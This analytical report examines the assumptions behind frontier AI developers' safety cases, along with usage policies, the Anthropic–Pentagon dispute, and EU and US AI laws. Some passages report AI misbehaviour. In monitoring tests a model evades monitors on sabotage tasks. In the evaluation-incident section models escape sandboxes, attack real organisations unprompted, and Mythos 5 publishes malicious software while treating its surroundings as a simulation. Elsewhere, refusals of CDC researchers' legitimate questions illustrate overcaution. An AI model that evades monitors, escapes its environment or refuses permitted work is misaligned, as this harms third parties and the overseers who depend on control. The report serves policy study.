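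OpenAI has chosen much wider coverage. It monitors full sessions inside the company, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and all tool-using work that Astra does for customers. OpenAI reports in the overview that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being noticed, it sometimes evaded the internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests, but they show that detection rates can fall even under full coverage, so a developer would need to measure both coverage and detection.

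Some misuse can be detected only across many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers have asked it to keep none.

### Stolen weights and retrained models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without classifiers, monitors or vetting. Almost every other assumption therefore depends on the weights staying secret.

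Anthropic's security protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments with new attack methods. Anthropic says no developer of comparable models is secure against those last two groups. ai.rud.is describes ten controls from Anthropic's report, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. OpenAI's overview mentions encrypting saved copies of the model but, unlike Anthropic's report, does not specify which attackers OpenAI's security should stop.

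Tighter safeguards also make a model's weights more attractive to steal, because theft becomes the best remaining way for a determined attacker to get unrestricted use of the model.

Retraining has a similar effect to theft but can be legitimate. A customer may train a model further on the customer's own examples, which can weaken the refusals that the developer taught the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats such fine-tuning as part of development, but its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. Under these definitions, a customer that fine-tunes a model does part of the development without having to argue for the model's safety. The developer can inspect or refuse a customer's training if it hosts the model, but not once it has published the weights.

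A customer can also train a different model to imitate the first, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the imitating model in coding, cyberattacks or biology. To make the transcripts less useful, Anthropic hides or paraphrases some of its models' reasoning. In tests, this clearly reduced the imitating model's gains in coding and cyberattacks, but results in biology were mixed. The defences covered only Fable 5 at the report's coverage date, and Anthropic calls them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

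### Evaluations that reached real organisations

A developer measures how good a model is at cyberattacks by giving it targets to attack in a sandbox, an environment that should have no route to real systems. The test's safety depends on that isolation because the developer has asked the model to attack.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had misconfigured some of these evaluations and that its models had reached real organisations. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

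The earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members complain that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account at least partly supports their complaint, because it confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation.

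The two companies' failures call for different remedies. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw, which is a reason to build stronger sandboxes. Anthropic's sandboxes were open from the start, which a routine network test before each run would probably have shown.

The model's own restraint was potentially a second layer of defence. Anthropic is most concerned about an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish malicious software in a public repository. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that evidence plainer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

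The model's restraint was therefore a poor backup for the sandbox. A model is most likely to treat its surroundings as simulated during an evaluation, which is also when a broken sandbox matters most. Multiplying the chance of a misconfigured sandbox by the chance that a model misbehaves in ordinary use would understate the risk, just as multiplying the failure chances of two engines did when both had the same cracked blades.

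Anthropic paused evaluations while it put preliminary measures in place. One is a classifier that detects in real time when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape a test environment. The company also concluded that it needed to have a process for verifying that sandboxes are sealed, set explicit boundaries in the model's instructions, and use monitoring that can intervene during a test.

Outside testers need their own operating conditions. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access deliberately enabled and the normal safeguards removed. In ten runs (about 8 per cent), a model acted against real targets without being instructed to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The test was configured correctly, but its design depended on the models staying within their task while connected to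 the internet.

### The assumptions and who controls them

| Assumption | Source | Who controls it | Is it measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted people use versions with weaker safeguards | Anthropic, The Next Web | The developer, and vendors for contractors | Partly; vendors' screening varied |
| Agents keep to their tools and permissions | Anthropic, OpenAI | The developer internally, customers elsewhere | Yes, where monitoring operates |
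| Classifiers run wherever the argument needs them | The Next Web | The developer | Not on feedback platforms for eleven months |
| Monitors read enough traffic and recognise harm | ai.rud.is, OpenAI | The developer | Coverage yes; detection mainly in tests |
| Weights stay secret | ai.rud.is | The developer and its computing suppliers | Controls listed; state attackers out of scope |
| Customers do not retrain or copy the model in harmful ways | *Safety cases for frontier AI*, ai.rud.is | The developer while it hosts the model, then nobody | Anthropic has tested its defences against copying |
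| Staff use the model under monitoring | ai.rud.is | The developer | Partly; some use leaves no log |
| Test environments are sealed | Anthropic | The developer, or an outside tester | Not reliably before July 2026 |

Most rows list the developer. That puts the developer in an easier position than a herbicide maker, which depends on thousands of farmers and the weather. The failures at Anthropic involved settings, logs and vendors that the company could have checked, and none required a customer to break a rule.

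### What would overturn the conclusions

Developers acknowledge in these documents that their conclusions could stop being true, but they are less specific about how they would respond.

When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it warned in the accompanying report that their effectiveness might change, and promised to monitor the extent to which the report's key points "continue to hold". The gap on the feedback platforms opened that same month and lasted eleven months.

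The April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the assessment. In the main findings, Anthropic admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considers them minor for a model of that capability, but says the standard of rigour they reflect would be "insufficient for more capable future models". This limit on the conclusion is useful, but would be easier to apply if Anthropic had specified how much more capable those models would be.

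The August report relies on the premise that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving signs. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this premise were false. The premise is hard to check because a model that could hide such an ability would leave little evidence of it.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and that it made the change because of uncertainty. It was right to be cautious, but if the rating can change while the argument stays the same, an outsider can't tell from the argument which further failure would change the rating again.

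Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the February report's section on AI systems that automate research relies substantially on evidence Anthropic has not published, including its internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, which ordinary readers do not have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight of the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026, but did not request one for the August report.

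The promised response has also become less definite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then, including five times in 2026. According to the change log, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and version 3.3 refined how the company updates its assessment of a single model between reports. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

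OpenAI's overview of Astra does not name any event that would void its conclusions. In response to the model's growing ability to evade monitors, OpenAI promises further investigation and other methods of checking alignment. But it has stopped work when an assumption failed. After its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, it paused certain training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. A nuclear operator's action statement would have set the terms of such a pause in advance.

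## AI usage policies, contracts and access restrictions

Customers control much of how an AI model is used, including which tools an agent gets, who reads its answers before anyone acts on them, and whether those answers are used to train another model. A developer can restrict some of these choices through a usage policy or a negotiated contract, or by building the service so that certain uses don't work. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it has little more than a licence with which to restrict use.

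### What the usage policies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use another company's app that runs on Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and doesn't mention agents.

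All three companies forbid users to get around their safeguards. This ban closely matches an assumption in the published safety arguments, because a classifier can stop a dangerous request only if it recognises it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict the use of a model's answers to train other models, which supports the assumption that nobody copies the model. OpenAI justifies this on safety grounds, saying that training on its outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. But its prohibition covers only models intended as alternatives to its own. A small model that designs toxins and doesn't compete with OpenAI's products would seem to fall outside that clause, although other clauses would probably prohibit it. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on its outputs without permission, which fits the safety reason better.

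Anthropic's clause on machines is the one that most resembles an engineering limit. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must be enforced "independent of model output". For example, if Claude ran a bakery's ovens, a separate thermostat would have to cut the power at the maximum temperature, whatever Claude had requested. An inspector could test this quickly. However, Anthropic's risk reports are mainly about catastrophes, so the clause would protect the bakers but does not support the argument in those reports.

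The same is true of human review. All three companies require some form of it for decisions that could seriously harm a person, such as those about employment or insurance. Anthropic, the most specific of the three, requires the reviewer to have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the result. It lets customers skip the review when the decision wholly favours the individual, such as a decision to pay an insurance claim.

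Other clauses have little to do with any safety argument. Anthropic and Google prohibit sexually explicit content, and OpenAI prohibits real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. A company can have good legal or commercial reasons for such rules, but it would not need to revise a risk report because a user generated an erotic story, for example.

| Clause | What it mainly protects | Can the developer see a breach? |
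|---|---|---|
| No bypassing of safeguards | The assumption that classifiers recognise dangerous requests | Often, from the requests |
| No copying of the model through its answers | The assumption that its abilities stay behind its safeguards | Sometimes, from patterns across accounts |
| Physical limits enforced apart from the model | People near the machine | Rarely, because the controller is at the customer's site |
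| Human review of high-stakes decisions | Applicants, patients and others affected | Rarely, because the review happens after the answer leaves the service |
| No sexually explicit content | Mainly the developer's legal position and reputation | Usually, from the requests and answers |

OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids attempts to break its safeguards without its permission. Under these rules, the monitors don't have to distinguish researchers from attackers. The rules also discourage outsiders from looking for failures the developer has missed, even though an outside tip exposed the contractors' unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

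### Detecting and punishing a breach

OpenAI's changelog shows that until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval before launching an application. In November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. OpenAI could hardly have reviewed every application at the scale that followed. Its 2026 policies again require prior approval for customers in national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models.

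For everyone else, enforcement starts with monitoring. Anthropic may warn a suspected violator, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. It says that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions. Both OpenAI and Google let users appeal.

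These policies therefore have a statement, a bound party, some checking and a penalty, but nothing like a nuclear action statement. Each company decides how to respond to a violation, and a customer can't tell from the text whether repeated violations will lead to a warning or a ban. British nuclear inspectors have similar discretion over whether to prosecute, but the licensee's other duties after a breach apply whether or not they do.

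In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its policies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

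Counts of banned accounts show that a company enforces its rules, but not how many people obey them. If a hypothetical developer bans 10,000 accounts for serious misuse, it may have caught 90 per cent of about 11,000 abusive accounts or 10 per cent of 100,000. A rise the following year could mean more misuse or better detection. One person may also hold hundreds of the accounts. To estimate compliance, the developer would have to examine a random sample of all traffic, flagged or not, but this would still miss breaches outside the service.

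### Terms that a deployer must pass on

A usage policy becomes binding through a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, make the policy part of the agreement people accept by using Claude. But a contract normally binds only the parties to it. Someone using a bank's chatbot may have no agreement with the model's developer, so the developer has to rely on the bank to apply the policy to that person.

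Google (2025) had customers agree, in an October 2025 version of its cloud terms that has since been replaced, not to allow third parties or their own end users to misuse the service. Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers, and requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. These duties pass from one party to the next, much as application conditions do on a railway. As on a railway, they can fail to reach the people who must meet them, for example if a bank hires a contractor to build its chatbot and never shows the contractor the policy.

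Intermediaries are a harder case because they can hide who is using the model. OpenAI's requirement of prior approval makes sense for platforms that resell direct access, and it does not apply to apps that only use a model to power their features. OpenAI may also grant exceptions for some otherwise prohibited uses, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. This resembles a regulator setting conditions for one drone operator, except that OpenAI earns money from the partner it approves.

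The usual weakness of these contracts is that the developer has little way to check compliance. Suppose a lender uses a model to assess loan applications and has promised that a trained employee will review every refusal. The developer can see the applications and the model's recommendations, but not whether the employee reads them or just clicks "confirm". An audit right would let the developer ask how long each of 200 reviews took and how many recommendations the employee changed. If the median review took four seconds and nobody had overturned a recommendation in a year, the reviews would provide little protection. None of the three usage policies gives the developer a right to inspect a customer's records, so it would need to negotiate one in the commercial contract.

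A developer that discovers the four-second reviews can terminate the lender's access, but it then loses a customer, and the applicants lose a service that may have been mostly sound. If the customer were a hospital, ending access overnight could be more dangerous than the breach. A better contract would specify a lesser penalty, such as requiring the lender to stop automated refusals until it had fixed the reviews.

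The developer can also change its policy without outside approval. OpenAI published its latest changes on 21 October 2026, thirty days before they took effect. Such notice helps customers comply, but the policies do not require a developer to check first whether a change removes something its safety argument relies on. A nuclear licensee must make that check before it alters an operating rule.

### A customer that refused the terms

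The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov is a version of Claude for national security work. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for this work were looser than the public ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court describes them as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or how it used the model, and had no access to the risk scores recorded by a monitor in Claude Gov. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the department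 had it. It was clear whom the restrictions bound, but Anthropic could not check compliance, and in practice could do little about a breach except refuse to supply the next model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws.

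The government argues that officials who answer to the public should decide how the military operates, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't add restrictions of its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The objection has some merit, because British offshore law lets an operator depart from its safety case in an emergency, and having to call the supplier during a battle would be a poor substitute for such a provision.

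Anthropic's case rested partly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that testing and training had not made Claude safe for lethal autonomous warfare. An aircraft manufacturer does much the same when it refuses to approve flight in icing conditions it hasn't tested. Reliability was only part of Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance. The company feared that Claude would collect more than the user intended, but it also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, which is a political judgement. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

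On 27 August the California court ruled mainly for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that one of the two laws did not support the designation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also cited an email from 4 March, after the formal designation, in which Michael said the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

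The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found a reasonable concern that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation was enough under this law, even without malicious intent. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments.

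The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The California record appears to weaken both points. The refusals it describes came from the ordinary commercial model used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. It was undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But the California court noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it.

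At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

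On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

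Neither ruling settles whether the department would have had to obey the restrictions if it had signed them, and nobody has shown that it broke them while they applied. The dispute tests whether a supplier can keep such terms when a powerful customer objects. The California court accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised its concerns. Unless competitors insist on the same terms, a supplier can do little more than decline the business. The designation made declining more damaging for Anthropic, which stood to lose other customers too.

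In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the ruling could discourage developers from setting any safeguards. But less than a month after the ruling, OpenAI published policies that require human judgement over the use of force and refer to prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. A customer that OpenAI can't observe could break these policies as easily as it could break Anthropic's.

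### Restrictions built into the service

A written term works only if the user decides to obey it, while a classifier can block a request for help with a weapon even if the user ignores the term. With a classifier, the developer no longer has to trust millions of users to comply, but it needs to know how often the classifier fails and how many attempts a determined person gets.

Suppose a classifier stops 98 per cent of such requests, and one success is enough to do harm (both assumptions are invented, and real help with a weapon would take many exchanges). Someone who can make 50 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. With ten accounts and five attempts on each, it returns to 64 per cent. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits evading a ban with another account, which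 gives the company grounds to close the other nine if it can link them to the same person.

A classifier has only the content of a request to act on, and a request to find a way into a company's server looks much the same from the company's security team as from an attacker. Because blocking all such requests would stop useful work and allowing them all would help attackers, Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which people can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic applies the same idea to a whole model with its Fable and Mythos versions. OpenAI reserves the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for approved users, and the public version refuses requests for them.

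Vetted access again relies on trusting users, though far fewer of them. The developer can check an applicant's employer and stated purpose, and it can withdraw access later, which gives the user a continuing reason to follow the rules. It is harder for the developer to know what the user does with the answers, or whether someone else is using the account. If 2,000 security firms each have 20 staff with access, the developer has admitted 40,000 people, most of whom it has never assessed. Approved accounts also become worth stealing. Vetted access therefore works best when the developer keeps monitoring approved users, perhaps with a higher threshold for blocking.

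Unlike written terms, built-in restrictions stop people who have done nothing wrong. Public health researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals because they were using safeguards set for the general public. A version suited to their work would have avoided the problem. The refusals later appeared in court as evidence that Anthropic's technology was unreliable. A developer that expects to have users who do critical work has good reason to arrange their access before an emergency.

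### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers, so the developer cannot monitor requests or close accounts. It can still attach a licence, and some licences contain detailed restrictions.

Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy that prohibits military uses and weapons development, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model must pass on the licence too. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The RAIL family of licences, which the research project BigScience used for its BLOOM model in 2022, similarly requires people who build on a model to impose the same restrictions on their own users. Other developers impose no such restrictions. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the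 MIT licence, which lets people use it for almost anything.

On paper, the Llama licence comes close to an operating condition, because it binds the licensee to specific restrictions and sets a consequence for breach. But it lacks checks on compliance, so Meta learns of a violation only if someone publishes or reports it. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese military described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but could do little else, because ending the licence would not have stopped the tool from working.

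Meta had the same problem a year earlier, when it gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting copies and download tools, but these couldn't remove the copies already on people's computers. No developer is known to have won a court case against someone for using open weights in a prohibited way. It isn't clear that copyright protects weights, because an automated training process produces them. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract, and somebody who gets the file from a friend may never have agreed to one.

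Users can remove the safeguards that come with an open-weight model. Researchers have removed most of Llama 2's trained refusals for less than $200 of computing, and anyone can delete a separate classifier included in the download. The FAA could restrict aircraft with Trent 1000 engines within days because it knew who flew them. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a published model can warn people, ask websites to stop hosting it and hold back the next version, but it can't stop existing copies from running. Before releasing open weights, the developer therefore has to complete a safety argument that holds even if users ignore the licence and remove the safeguards.

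## AI laws that attach conditions to models and their uses

A developer can change its usage policy at any time, and a customer that breaks the policy usually risks only losing access to the model. A law can bind both, with penalties they cannot negotiate away. The European Union has written such duties for organisations that use AI in sensitive decisions, but they do not apply yet. For the most capable models, European and American lawmakers mostly let developers write their own conditions, then require them to disclose or follow those conditions.

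### Instructions that a European deployer must follow

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as choosing job applicants and assessing credit, and Annex I covers products such as machinery and lifts. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work a deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures that let people oversee it. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so a provider can record many of its assumptions there. Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions. They must also assign human oversight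 to competent people, according to the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

Suppose a provider has tested a hiring system only on applications written in German. The provider instructs employers to use the system only for German applications and to have a recruiter read every application it rejects. An employer that runs Polish applications through the system, or rejects applicants whose applications nobody has read, would breach Article 26. The employer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, so that an inspector can examine them. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

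Article 25 covers deployers that change a system's purpose. If the employer starts using the hiring system to decide whom to dismiss, it probably becomes the provider of a new high-risk system and has to assess that system itself. The same happens to a bank that uses a general chatbot to score loan applicants. The rule is sensible because whoever abandons the old assumption has to produce a new safety argument.

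The original provider must normally help the new provider with information and access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer therefore has a reason to forbid high-risk uses in its policy even if it does not plan to enforce the ban.

Deployers were originally due to start following these rules in August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Even once the rules apply, they will do little to support the arguments in developers' risk reports. A company that uses a model to write software is not usually deploying a high-risk system, and a person at home who asks a model for help with a weapon is not a deployer.

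### When a justification would no longer hold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

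The European Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cautions that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign it still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". It must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. These requirements are close to what ONR expects of a nuclear safety case.

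A provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples are:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about;
- the model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, perhaps through new tools or further training;
- people are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways;
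- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new findings cast doubt on the tests or the risk assessment.

If a developer plans to give its agents a memory that lasts between tasks, and this materially changes what they can do, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. If customers start connecting the model to hospital equipment on their own initiative, the developer only has to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out. It might not find out, because the Code lists collecting information on breaches of use restrictions as only one of eleven example monitoring methods. Even if they learn of no such change, developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

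Updating a report doesn't make a model safer. A separate measure in the Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are no longer acceptable, but each provider judges acceptability by criteria it wrote itself. The Code does require providers to include a safety margin, though, in case someone bypasses or switches off a safeguard. A developer that assumed its classifiers always ran, as Anthropic did with its contractors' traffic, would have left out that margin.

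### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or ignoring such a request.

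Article 93 also lets the AI Office hold talks with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. For example, a developer might commit to running its classifiers on every route to a model, including the platforms where contractors test it. Once the Commission made that commitment binding, the safety case assumption would become an operating condition for that one company, much like the conditions that NOPSEMA attaches to an offshore safety case.

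The Commission needs people who can tell which assumptions a safety argument depends on if it is to use this power well. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wrote in 2025 that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and urged it to expand its safety unit to 100. Outsiders can help a little by reporting suspected breaches. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the AI Office has opened channels for this.

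### Publishing a restriction and keeping it

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when it releases a new model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the comparable European disclosures go to regulators instead of the public.

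A developer can meet this duty without enforcing any restrictions. If it publishes a ban on designing toxins, a customer who designs one may breach the contract and break other laws, but does not violate SB 53. The developer would be liable only if it had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk, for example by claiming to monitor for toxins when it didn't.

California's SB 53 is more binding where it requires large developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that promises in its framework to screen all outside traffic with classifiers breaks the law if it leaves them off. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

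The developer decides what to promise, though. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a breach by promising less. It can also drop a promise without permission, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

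For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $600 million in Europe. The California total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. It might treat a classifier that was off for a month as one violation, or as one for each day. California also requires smaller developers to publish their restrictions, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

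SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Anthropic probably had no duty to tell California about the misconfigured tests in which its models reached real organisations. Nobody was hurt, and without an injury the law requires a report only if there is catastrophic harm or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of such harm. The European Code would probably require a report within five days if the breaches counted as serious. The five days begin only when the company learns that its model was involved, so the three months before Anthropic noticed wouldn't have counted.

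SB 53 also would have given Anthropic little help in its dispute with the Pentagon. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a text closer to California's.

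### A voluntary commitment in Washington

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The commitment covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls it voluntary and nonbinding, and says that self-regulation amounts to "no regulation".

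That judgment is too harsh on audits in general, because an outside auditor could find a disabled classifier whether or not a law required the audit. But if the audit were voluntary, a company that disliked the findings could drop the auditor without breaking the law. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government.

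### Export controls on two models

The United States has come closest to licensing a model through its export laws. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the order covered even the company's own staff outside the country, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide. The suspension cut off Americans too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably check which users were foreign nationals.

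Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a letter quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- proactively detect and address security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these and future models;
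- tell the government about any malicious activity.

These resemble licence conditions, but an inspector would struggle to use them. The passage about them in Lutnick's letter specifies no measure of proactive detection, no deadline for reports and no penalty, although the government could presumably bring back the licence requirement.

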